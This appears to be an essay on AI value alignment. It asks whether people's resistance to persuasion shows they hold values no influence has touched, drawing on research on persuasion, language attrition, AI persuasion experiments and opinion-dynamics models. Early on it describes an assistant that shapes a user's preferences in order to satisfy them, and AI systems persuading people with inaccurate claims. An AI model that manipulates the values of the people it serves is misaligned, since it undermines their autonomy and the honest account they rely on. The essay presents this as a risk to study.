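# Does Resistance to Persuasion Show That People Have Uninfluenced Values?

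## The argument from resistance to an uninfluenced baseline

Value alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems act on human values. Before building a system, its designers have to decide whose values it should serve, and which of those values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) treats this choice as the field's fundamental issue, and lists direct users, the wider population and policymakers among the candidates. The values, preferences or principles the designers choose are the system's alignment target.

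Most AI alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why this assumption causes trouble in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, there is a further problem. Soothing her worries may score better than pressing her about her diet, in which case Alice would end up content with habits that would once have horrified her, and the assistant would have satisfied preferences it helped to produce.

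There is some evidence that AI systems can do this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Both results concern opinions and beliefs, so they don't show how far an AI system can change what people care about most. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about the opposite failure, value lock-in, in which present values become so entrenched that later legitimate change is difficult. An assistant could cause this by learning a user's past values and repeatedly drawing the user back towards them.

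Designers therefore have a reason to look for values that their system has not influenced, and preferably that nobody else has either. Research on persuasion appears to show that people have such values. If people mostly ignore attempts to change their minds, perhaps they have some values that such attempts have never influenced.

### The argument in five steps

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as honesty in public officials. A belief is a view about what is the case, such as the view that the mayor took a bribe. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish values from momentary wants, practical goals and commitments to being a certain kind of person. They describe values as the most abstract of these layers and as relatively persistent. Influence is any outside cause that changes a person's values, whether or not anyone meant to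 persuade. It can come from parents, schools, newspapers, friends or AI systems.

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People reject messages that conflict with what they already value.
2. Mass persuasion therefore moves their values little.
3. Influence has therefore left their present values largely untouched.
4. Their present values are therefore close to what they would value if no influence had ever occurred. That is their uninfluenced baseline.
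5. An AI system may therefore serve those values, since neither the system nor anyone else put them there.

Steps 1 and 2 have respectable support, at least for beliefs. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for assessing what others tell them. Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, argues that these mechanisms make people largely immune to propaganda, political campaigns and advertising. He makes an exception for good arguments and for sources that have earned a person's trust. This exception is large because it covers a small child's parents, and few other sources are ever trusted as much. Mercier is also writing about beliefs, and he does not claim that people have a core of values that influence never reached. Anyone who uses his work to support step 1 has already substituted values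 for beliefs.

However, the argument depends mostly on the inference from step 2 to step 3, that people who are hard to move now were not moved before. A persuasion experiment typically shows adults a message and records how much they change, so it measures a rate of change under one kind of pressure at one time of life. To infer a lifetime total from that rate, the defender has to assume that the same people were equally hard to move at four and at fourteen, and that the small shifts they did undergo cancelled out instead of adding up. Steps 1 and 2 support neither assumption.

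The rest of the argument depends on the move from "not moved" in step 4 to "legitimate" in step 5. Even if step 4 is true, a person might wish he could get rid of a fear of strangers that is as free of outside influence as anything in him. He might also defend the sense of fairness that his school drilled into him more firmly than any other value. Kanwal and Tran point out that moral education and democratic institutions set out to form values such as fairness and tolerance, and regard this as part of their job. Step 5 needs a principle connecting where a value came from with whether it deserves to be served, and the argument doesn't supply one.

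Step 4 changes the meaning of "influence", although it looks like a restatement of step 3. Carroll and colleagues note that before saying a system influenced someone, one must answer the question "relative to what?" They use as their baseline how the person's evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing. On that baseline, everything Alice took from her parents, her doctor and the advertisements of her childhood counts as uninfluenced, because the AI had no part in it. Step 4 needs a baseline that excludes the influence of her parents and doctor too, and it is hard to say what Alice would be like without it.

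The evidence for steps 1 and 2 concerns mass persuasion. At most it could show that people's values are roughly what they would have been without the campaigns, which is a much weaker conclusion than step 4. This weaker conclusion may still interest a designer who worries only that an AI system will shape the values it is meant to aim at. But that designer needs evidence about AI systems rather than mass campaigns, because AI systems talk to people one at a time and may earn their trust.

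### Four properties that the argument runs together

A value is *stable* if it changes little as the years go by. It is *resistant* if it changes little when the person meets a message against it now. It is *history-independent* if the person would have arrived at it from any starting point and through any order of influences. And it is *uninfluenced* if it matches what the person would value had a stated kind of influence never occurred. Persuasion experiments measure resistance, and the argument needs the absence of influence. The two would have to go together for the inference to work, and ordinary cases show that they need not. (Several of the cases in the table are not values at all, but the logic is the same.)

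| Everyday case | Stable | Resistant | History-independent | Uninfluenced by other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of pain | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An adult's native language | yes | yes | no | no |
| Knowing the multiplication table | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A conviction that nobody has ever challenged | yes | no | probably not | no |
| A newborn's ear for speech sounds | no | no | yes | yes, or nearly |

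The argument places all values in the top row. Some may belong there, but several lower rows are at least as plausible.

A value that people have few reasons ready to support could stay unchanged for decades simply because nobody had challenged it, and a yearly survey would record it as very stable. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested the idea that most values are like this because nearly everyone accepts them and hardly anyone questions them. Asking participants to analyse their reasons for particular values was enough to change those values. In a further experiment, the change appeared only among participants who had not received supporting reasons from the experimenters. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, then attacked the value of equality directly. People who had prepared a defence of it beforehand gave way less than people who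 had not.

An outcome can be independent of a person's history and still depend on influence. Two children may learn the multiplication table in different orders, one from a good teacher and the other from a bad one, and both end up knowing that seven times eight is fifty-six. Neither would have learned this without being taught. So even if everyone arrived at the same value whatever route they took, this would not show that nobody had influenced them.

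### An adult's native language

A person's native language is very resistant to persuasion, yet it depends completely on exposure. No advertising campaign will persuade a Swede to give up Swedish, but nobody would conclude from this that she would have spoken it without ever hearing it.

International adoption comes close to a direct test of what language a person would have spoken if she had grown up elsewhere. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, studied 19 young adults who had come from China to Sweden at about 18 months old on average. None of them could speak Chinese. If they had stayed in China, they would presumably have grown up speaking Chinese and held on to it as firmly as their neighbours in Stockholm hold on to Swedish.

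In adults the resistance is considerable. Köpke and Genevska-Hanke (2018), in *First Language Attrition and Dominance*, followed a Bulgarian speaker who had lived in Germany for 17 years. Bulgarian speakers can often leave out the subject pronoun, and this speaker had begun to include it noticeably more often than a comparison group did. After three weeks back in Bulgaria, the difference disappeared. This is weak evidence because it covers one person and one feature of grammar, but it illustrates a settled disposition, meaning a tendency that someone returns to after temporary changes.

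Even something very resistant to change can still change. *First Language Attrition* (Gallo, Bermudez-Margaretto and colleagues, 2021) reviews how healthy adults lose some command of their first language. Among German Jewish refugees who fled to English-speaking countries before the Second World War, the strongest predictor of loss was how negatively they felt about German. Children are far less resistant, and adopted children who lose all contact with their first language lose it quickly and almost completely. Gallo and colleagues add that researchers still dispute how sharply the end of adolescence marks the change, but the argument here needs only the broad contrast between children and adults. A researcher who tested only adults would find that their first language is hard to change, but would not learn how easily they could have had a different one.

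Another finding in the adoption study bears on the idea of an untouched core. Norrman and colleagues had participants watch a silent comedy while syllables played through earphones, and recorded the brain's automatic response when a different syllable interrupted a run of identical ones. The adoptees responded more strongly to a change of Mandarin tone than to a change between two Swedish vowels, even though they had gone more than 15 years without any extended exposure to Chinese. Native Chinese speakers showed the same pattern, while native Swedish speakers showed no significant difference between the two. The sample is small, and a trace in hearing is much less than a language, but the adoptees could not have reported this effect of their early exposure. If values can carry similar traces, a person's sincere sense that a value is simply her own is weak evidence that it has no outside source.

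The language case also suggests that even strong resistance to change is not, by itself, evidence that a trait escaped influence. Children learn language from others while they are easy to shape, and what they learn then becomes hard to change. Resistance would be evidence of an uninfluenced core if whatever people took from others stayed easy to replace, but language does not.

A defender can correctly reply that values are not languages. The example leaves open whether values come from exposure, as languages do, and evolution may have supplied some of them more or less ready-made, as it did the dislike of pain. But the example does show that we cannot infer a lack of influence from resistance to change. Measuring how hard a value is to change today cannot tell us whether it arose like the dislike of pain or was learned like Swedish.

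### Two other explanations of resistance

Here, a person's filter is the rule that determines how far a message moves her, given what she already accepts. The vigilance that Mercier describes is one candidate for this filter, and loyalty, habit and boredom may also contribute. Each message that moves her changes what she accepts, and therefore how far later messages will move her. After enough messages, she may reach a fixed point, a set of values that the messages she keeps receiving no longer change.

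A persuasion campaign may fail because people's values have never been influenced (the untouched-core reading) or because earlier influence has already changed them as much as it can (the fixed-point reading). Both readings predict that the campaign will have no measurable effect.

If we are looking at fixed points, it matters how many there are. A marble in an egg tray settles in one hollow and stays there under small pushes, but which hollow it settles in depends on how someone shook the tray. Values that behave like this are path-dependent, meaning that they depend on which influences came before, or in what order, as well as on the filter and the messages arriving now. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, uses the term more strictly, for cases where the order of past events matters, and uses "phat dependence" for cases where only the collection of events matters. Either kind of dependence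 would make a person's values partly the result of chance events in their life.

A marble in a bowl, by contrast, rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so its final position depends only on the bowl's shape. A filter might similarly steer people to the same values whatever they heard along the way. Page stresses that history can matter at every step of a process and still have no effect on the long-run result. His example is Early Stuart England, where the eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat at any moment depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often.

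If human values worked in this way, the designer would be better off than with the egg tray, because people's values would not depend on who happened to reach them first. The values would still be the product of influence, and they would be only as good as the filter that selected them, which may itself owe something to upbringing. We can't tell whether values are like the tray or the bowl by measuring resistance, because the marble sits still in both. To find out, we would have to compare people who started in different places, or who met the same influences in a different order. The adoption study makes roughly this comparison for language.

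## How people filter persuasion, and how far the filter protects values

The claim that people reject messages that clash with their views is part of a theory about how humans can benefit from listening to each other. Mercier explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that communication lasts in a species only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average. If receivers mostly lost by listening, they would evolve to stop, much as cave-dwelling animals may lose their sight. Mercier therefore rejects the idea that our ancestors started out gullible and slowly became suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Humans take in far more information from each other than other great apes do, and Mercier argues that they can do this only because they check what others tell them.

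The filter lets useful messages in as well as keeping harmful ones out, which is why Mercier calls it open vigilance. This already somewhat weakens the inference from resistance to uninfluenced values, because even someone whose filter works well has been influenced a great deal by other people, though most of that influence had to pass her checks first.

### Three checks on a message

Sperber and colleagues describe checks on the source of a message, on its content, and on any argument that comes with it.

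To check a source, listeners use what they know or can see about the speaker to decide how much to trust her. A reliable speaker must be competent, meaning that she has real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this listener. Both can change with the subject and the occasion. You might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling you one. Judging this every time takes effort, so people also rely on quick general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people judged how trustworthy a face looked after seeing it for a tenth of a second. These judgements correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit.

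The listener's existing views affect this check mainly through the speaker's track record. She can judge his past statements only by her own beliefs. If he keeps telling her things she thinks are false, he will look incompetent to her, even if he was right each time.

The check on content compares the message with the few background beliefs that the listener calls to mind anyway to understand it. If they conflict, she has to reject the message or revise her beliefs. When a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant round the corner, she rejects the message. When Gil, whom she took to be in his early twenties, tells her that he is 29, she corrects her guess. The choice is harder when she is confident in both her own belief and the speaker. Sperber and colleagues expect her to make the smallest change that restores coherence, which means giving up either the belief or her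 trust in the speaker, whichever is weaker. The result of the check therefore depends almost entirely on what she already accepts, and how strongly.

An argument can persuade a listener who would not take the speaker's word for its conclusion. In another of their examples, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he has one, but instead of asking Andy to trust her, she points out that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy checks her premises and whether the conclusion follows from them. If both hold up, he accepts a conclusion that he had resisted. His opinions don't affect whether the conclusion follows, but they do affect whether he accepts the premises, because he must already believe each one or be willing to take it on trust.

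This is why Mercier makes an exception for good arguments. He told 80,000 Hours about laboratory studies in which people confidently give the wrong answer to a logical puzzle, then change their minds quite easily when someone shows them why it is wrong. But everyone accepts the premises of a logical puzzle. Two people who disagree about whether loyalty matters more than honesty may not share enough premises to argue from.

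### The same message and opposite verdicts

Suppose Lucy tells Anna and Ben that Gil is only 22, and both know that nobody qualifies as a doctor that young. Anna has believed for years that Gil is a doctor, while Ben met him yesterday and vaguely gathered that he was one. If both trust Lucy to the same moderate degree, Anna will conclude that Lucy is mistaken, and Ben will conclude that Gil is not a doctor. Both have checked Lucy's claim in the same way and equally well, and neither has made an error of reasoning.

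A plausibility check is supposed to measure new claims against the listener's existing beliefs, since she has nothing else to judge them by. The filter therefore protects those beliefs because she held them first. None of the three checks tests how she acquired them. Anna's conviction that Gil is a doctor gets the same protection whether she saw his diploma or heard it from a gossip when she was ten. In the same way, an adult's filter will protect a value she got from her parents or schoolteachers just as it would protect one that nobody gave her, if she has any such values.

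Observation can correct some beliefs. Sperber and colleagues point out that people generally trust their eyes and ears over their memory. If you think Joan is in the garden and then hear her talking in the living room, you change your mind without deliberating. It is much harder to think of an observation that would correct a value. Experience can change what people care about, but someone who thinks that obedience matters more than independence will not learn that it doesn't by looking or listening. So if the theory extends to values at all, their protection probably depends even more on the beliefs and values a person already has.

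The filter also makes mistakes. Mercier thinks that in the modern media environment, people reject good information much more often than they accept bad information. He notes that people who hold false beliefs about vaccines or stolen elections have nearly always heard the correct version and rejected it. His claim is about facts, but if something similar is true of values, a strong filter would protect a cruel or foolish value about as well as a decent one.

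### What election campaigns achieve

The best evidence that mass persuasion does little comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on the leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements of real campaigns, and added nine original studies of doorstep canvassing. In most of these experiments, the campaign contacted a randomly selected group of voters, and the researchers compared their choice of candidate with that of uncontacted voters. This design rules out the explanation that effects are small because rival campaigns cancel each other out, since a rival who didn't know which voters were in which group would have reached both groups equally.

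The pooled results depend a good deal on the kind of election and on when the researchers measured the effect.

| Kind of contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
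| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The figure in the top row means that a campaign changes about one vote for every 800 people it contacts, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. Their own nine studies also averaged zero. The effects on ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a proposal, are clearly above zero. The average for primaries is even larger, but its interval is too wide for the average to be reliable.

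Voters in all these contests presumably have much the same filters, yet a leaflet works for a ballot measure and fails for a Senate race. Kalla and Broockman argue that in a general election most people can go by the party labels on the ballot, and by election day they have also heard from the news nearly all the information they care to keep. That leaves a canvasser very little to add. Canvassing early in the year sometimes has an effect, but it is gone by November.

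If this is right, late campaigns fail because voters have already been influenced a great deal, by months of news and by an attachment to a party that may be decades old. That counts against the untouched-core reading and is close to the fixed-point reading. Kalla and Broockman did not study where the party attachments came from, so their results can't settle the matter, but a defender of the argument can't cite the zero effect as evidence that nothing had influenced these voters before.

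The zero is also an average across voters, who can differ in how they respond. Early in the 2016 campaign, the canvassing group Working America ran experiments to find out which kinds of voters responded, and then concentrated on them. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. So some people remained persuadable right up to election day, but finding them took unusual effort.

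All these experiments measured which candidate people chose, but people's choices and values can change independently. A voter could come to care much more about the environment and still vote for the same party, or switch parties over a scandal without changing what she cares about.

### Opposed groups move in the same direction

If people's existing values decide which messages they accept, an article in favour of a flat tax should persuade Republicans, who tend to like the idea, more than Democrats, who tend not to. It might even make Democrats more opposed to it.

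Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that neither thing usually happens. According to the governance and politics research network EGAP, the book draws on 23 randomised experiments. In a draft of the book, Coppock (2019) describes one that he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul called for a flat tax of 14.5%, and others read nothing. Coppock considered the article long, technical and short of evidence, and hardly expected it to change minds. The researchers ran the experiment with about 1,000 Americans recruited online, and again with policy professionals in Washington. Among participants who read nothing, Democrats and Republicans were more than a point apart on a seven-point scale of support in the online sample, and about two and a half points apart among the professionals. Reading the article raised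 support for the flat tax among both parties in both samples, by between half a point and a full point.

Across the experiments, a typical message moves people by about 5 percentage points, and different groups move in the same direction by roughly the same amount. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains. A large enough experiment will often detect a difference between groups, such as 3 points in one and 5 in another, but Coppock found no case in which a message moved one group towards its position and another away from it.

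This supports one part of the argument for an uninfluenced core and weakens another. Mass persuasion does have small effects, as step 2 requires. But the reason given in step 1 looks wrong, at least for messages like these, because a single article has little effect on supporters and opponents alike. If the Democrats moved about as far as the Republicans did, their prior opposition to the flat tax did not make them resist the article more. They ended up less favourable to the tax because they started out less favourable to it.

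Bayesian models of learning show how a filter that relies so heavily on prior views can still produce parallel movement. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before she sees the data, and new evidence multiplies the odds by an amount that depends on how well it fits each possibility. If a piece of evidence is one and a half times as likely to turn up when a claim is true as when it is false, someone who gave the claim a 20% chance will now give it 27%, and someone who gave it 60% will now give it 69%. They move by similar amounts because they agree about how strong the evidence is, though they still disagree about the claim. If they distrusted the source to different degrees, they would also disagree about the strength of the evidence, and they would no longer move in parallel. Coppock says that his experiments show whether information changes attitudes, not how.

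His results also suggest why people seem more closed-minded than they are. He imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. On a 100-point scale, her support for the wall slips from 2 to 1 and her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8, but her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25. She would no doubt say that she had rejected everything he said. But "reject" can mean either that she disliked the message or that it had no effect on her, and the theory of vigilance depends on the second meaning.

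A defender can still argue for gating on two grounds. First, Coppock mostly sets aside group cues, meaning information about which side favours a policy, and Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that party cues matter a great deal. Coppock's example of a group cue's effect is the drop in support for the wall. Second, people in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, but at home they can choose what to read, so their values may protect them by guiding that choice. This protection fails whenever someone else controls what they see.

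Coppock also shows how small changes in opinion can add up over time. Between 2001 and 2017, the Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans about same-sex marriage. Support rose in all 19 demographic groups that Pew tracked, by an average of about 1.6 percentage points a year (1.2 among Republicans and 2.1 among Democrats). On abortion, Republicans and Democrats moved apart over about 30 years. Coppock warns that such surveys can't identify what caused the change, and that different people may have joined each group over time. Still, same-sex marriage is closer to people's values than tax policy is, and a researcher who tested one advertisement in any of those years might well have concluded that opinion on same-sex marriage was very hard to move.

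### Believing first and rejecting later

The theory of vigilance assumes that people can understand a message without believing it. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, deny this. On the view they call Spinozan, anyone who processes a claim automatically believes it, and rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested may never reject the claim.

Part of their evidence is that repetition makes claims more believable. Psychologists have documented this for 45 years, and it happens even with claims that people know to be false. For example, repetition has raised truth ratings for "The Earth is a perfect square". Other evidence comes from experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues that divided participants' attention. In one, participants read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that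 it was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true.

Sperber and colleagues, among them Mercier, reply that nobody has any reason to check a claim about Monishnas, because nothing follows if it is false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. On this account, people save effort by being careful only with messages that are relevant to them. Sperber and colleagues compare this with walking down a crowded street, where we keep an eye on other people's paths without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

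The reply works well against the Hopi experiment but less well against another of Gilbert's experiments that Porot and Mandelbaum describe. Participants read a police report that included details marked as false, then recommended a prison sentence. Distracted participants recommended longer sentences when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when they were exculpatory. The reply is weaker here because details about a crime are relevant to someone choosing the punishment. The dispute remains open, but a cautious reading is that the filter works better when people are paying attention and care about the answer than when they are half-listening to something they have heard many times, which is how a lot of ordinary influence happens.

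For the most deeply held views, the two accounts agree more than one might expect. Porot and Mandelbaum think that people update most of their beliefs quite sensibly, but that a "psychological immune system" rejects information which threatens beliefs central to their self-image. As a possible example they cite a study of 86 countries by Michelitch and Utych, who found that attachment to parties peaks just before elections, about 6 percentage points above quieter periods. One might have expected the extra information to loosen these attachments. (Rallies and advertising could also explain the peak, and Porot and Mandelbaum accept that more than one factor is involved.)

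Both theories therefore predict that a direct attack on someone's core commitments will usually fail. But if Porot and Mandelbaum are right, we can infer from the failure that the commitment has become part of how she sees herself, and almost anything can become part of that, including a football club. Their account also allows for more influence that she never noticed and so never resisted.

A critical *Book Review* of Mercier's 2020 book on gullibility, published on the website Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are not gullible in general. But it argues that if people reject what doesn't fit their preconceptions, they are credulous about what does, and a manipulator can exploit this. The filter therefore gives values little protection against a message presented as an extension of something the listener already cares about. A man who values loyalty to his country may reject the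 suggestion that loyalty is overrated but readily accept that loyal citizens report on their neighbours. His value has then changed in an important way without any clash that would have put him on his guard.

The review also objects that vigilance did not evolve for mass media, in which strangers compete to send messages to millions. Mercier agrees that the modern environment is bizarre, but compares it with the modern diet. People can now get almost unlimited calories for little money, yet most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need. He thinks our errors in handling information are similarly modest, and that when messages from unknown sources flood in, we usually ignore the ones we disagree with. The comparison is perhaps less reassuring than he intends, because eating 10% too much every day is enough to make a person overweight.

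### Values that nobody asserts

Epistemic vigilance guards against misinformation, so it applies to what people communicate, especially claims that could be true or false. People pick up many of their values in other ways. A girl may come to value tidiness because her parents are tidy, because they praise her when she clears up, or because her school makes everyone do it. Nobody asserts that tidiness is valuable, so she has no claim to compare with her background beliefs and no premise to dispute.

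A defender can reasonably reply that Mercier's evolutionary argument covers more than sentences. He illustrates it with gazelles that leap on the spot to show wild dogs how fit they are, and with the hormones through which a foetus competes with its mother for resources. If creatures evolve to resist any signal that regularly harms them, children should have some defence against harmful examples and rewards as well as against lies. Sperber and colleagues also review evidence that small children evaluate what they are told. At 16 months, infants notice when someone misuses a familiar word. Two-year-olds contradict statements they think are false. By three, children prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and around four they become much more selective.

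But the same theory explains why these defences would be low at home. Vigilance is useful when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, and Sperber and colleagues use people teaching their own children as an example of speakers who have nothing to gain by misleading anyone. A child with a well-designed filter should therefore accept most of what her parents teach her. A preference for kind and competent informants would also lead her towards her parents, whether they were Quakers or Spartans. So the theory gives no reason to expect the filter to block early influence, and some reason to expect it to let that influence in.

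### Persuasion by AI systems

In explaining why mass persuasion fails, Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people often can't tell where a message comes from and can't exchange arguments with whoever sent it. Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections, and a campaign can run a million such conversations at once. People who are largely immune to advertising might therefore still be persuaded by chatbots. The interview's host said Mercier considered most stories about AI making misinformation radically worse to be nonsense. There is now much better evidence on how far AI systems can persuade people.

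*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, British adults rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

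The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 percentage points more than the unrelated chat did, compared with 6.9 points for canvassers and 4.7 for members of the public. The AI systems averaged about 14 points in the experiments with debaters and members of the public. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

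These effects are large compared with those of leaflets and newspaper articles, and they do not fit step 1 well. Someone who opposes a proposal and supports it fifteen minutes later has not rejected a message because it conflicted with her views. Mercier's theory fits these results better than the argument that borrows from it, because the theory makes an exception for good arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across all types of persuader, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely.

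The biggest problem for the theory is that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). These people apparently could not tell a competent and honest source from a careless one. This is understandable, because a listener who knows little about a policy has few background beliefs to check a statistic against, and a stranger in a text chat offers few clues to his motives. People who already knew more about an issue were somewhat better placed to judge. Among them, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among people who knew less.

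The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The follow-up was not part of the study's original plan, but return rates were similar whether people had talked to an AI or a human. Most people thus ended up roughly where they would have been without the conversation. We would expect this if their policy attitudes were settled dispositions that a conversation shifts only for a while, or if they forgot the 37 claims or heard opposing ones.

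In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

None of these experiments measured values. A man who wants poor families to be able to afford a home may support rent control until a chatbot tells him that it reduces the supply of housing. His new belief about the policy's consequences has changed his view of it, but he still wants the same thing for poor families. Since the AI systems persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and figures, much of the change may have been of this kind. Even the donations may reflect new beliefs about how much good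 a pound can do, since the researchers had instructed the AI to talk about that.

The other recent experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite have the same limitation. Lin and colleagues (2025) shifted voters' preferences. Costello and colleagues (2026) persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, whereas the earlier experiment had talked people out of them. Two further studies from 2026 changed what people bought and whether they signed petitions or gave money. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) came closest to values. They found that advice from an AI could change people's moral stance, although their title adds that people do not defer to it "blindly". But someone can change her verdict on a moral question while caring about the same things. Before the ten-month follow-up, no one had tracked the effects of persuasive conversations with an AI for longer than two months.

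So a defender can still say that AI systems have not been shown to change what people fundamentally care about, but this defence relies on missing evidence. The failure of leaflets and advertisements is no longer a reason to expect values to hold, because policy attitudes also withstood such material fairly well, yet fifteen minutes with a chatbot changed those attitudes considerably. In the experiments on values as truisms, merely asking people for their reasons changed their values, which also weakens the defence.

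These experiments also differ greatly from the way people use AI systems. Almost all the participants talked to a stranger, a handful of times at most, about a subject they hadn't chosen. Someone who consults the same assistant every day for years may come to trust it, and may hear the same considerations from it hundreds of times. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or make them add up. If each conversation leaves even a seventh of its initial effect, as the first ones did after several months, the answer depends on how people filter the next message once the last one has slightly changed what they accept.

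## What repeated filtering does to values: fixed points and path dependence

A single equation is enough to follow a person through a long series of messages:

new value = old value + acceptance × (message − old value)

The person's value and the message are points on a scale. Acceptance is the fraction of the gap between them that her value moves toward the message. It is 0 if she ignores the message and 1 if she adopts it completely. Her filter sets acceptance, which in the simplest version depends only on the size of the gap.

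Researchers developed models of this kind mainly for opinions. In their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often formalise individual values in much the same way. This modelling convention doesn't show that values actually change like this. We can use the models to work out what a given filter would do to values, but not to find out what filter anyone has.

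### Twins who hear the same two messages

Suppose 0 on the scale means always putting fairness to strangers before family, and 10 means always putting family first. Ida and Nora are twins who both start at 5. For years, they alternately hear their grandmother preach 8 and their teacher preach 2. Each twin moves halfway toward any message within 3 points of her current position and ignores the rest.

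Ida hears her grandmother first. The message is exactly 3 away, so she moves to 6.5. The teacher's 2 is now 4.5 away, and she ignores it. Her grandmother's next message takes her to 7.25, and she keeps approaching 8. Nora hears the teacher first and moves to 3.5. Her grandmother's 8 is now 4.5 away, so she ignores it and approaches 2.

| Messages heard | Ida (8 first) | Nora (2 first) | Ida with no filter | Nora with no filter |
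|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 7.25 | 2.75 | 6.13 | 3.88 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 2.75 | 4.06 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 7.91 | 2.09 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The fixed points here are 8 and 2. Someone at 8 already agrees with the grandmother and ignores the teacher, so neither can move her. The starting values that lead to a fixed point are called its basin of attraction. Everyone who starts above 5 ends up at 8, and everyone who starts below 5 ends up at 2.

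The order of the messages matters only for someone who starts at exactly 5, which may make the example seem contrived, but a slightly more open filter widens this range. If the twins accepted messages up to 4 away, the first message would decide the outcome for anyone starting between 4 and 6. A girl who started at 5.9 and heard the teacher first would move to 3.95, slightly too far from her grandmother's message to accept it, and would end up at 2.

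Now suppose that a researcher visits the twins after ten messages. He gives Ida the case for 2 and Nora the case for 8, and neither moves at all. By the reasoning in the argument from resistance, he should conclude that each twin has a core of values that influence has not touched. Yet they are almost 6 points apart, with the same filter and the same two advisers. Neither is at 5, where both would have stayed if they had never met the grandmother or the teacher. (How they came to be at 5 in the first place is another matter.)

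Their resistance is also narrower than the researcher's test suggests. When Ida is at 8, she ignores a message at 2, but if she hears 5, 4, 3 and 2 in a row, she moves to 6.5, 5.25, 4.13 and 3.06. By then she would ignore her grandmother. But if her grandmother speaks after each of the four messages, Ida accepts the 5 and ignores the other three. So her filter keeps her near 8 through this sequence only if her grandmother keeps speaking to her.

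Without the filter, each twin moves halfway toward every message and ends up swinging between 4 and 6. Someone who started at 0 or 10 would too, because every message halves the distance between any two people who hear it. After ten messages, a gap of 10 points shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. The unfiltered twins' values therefore come to depend entirely on who is talking to them now rather than on their early years, and if the teacher retires, both twins drift to 8.

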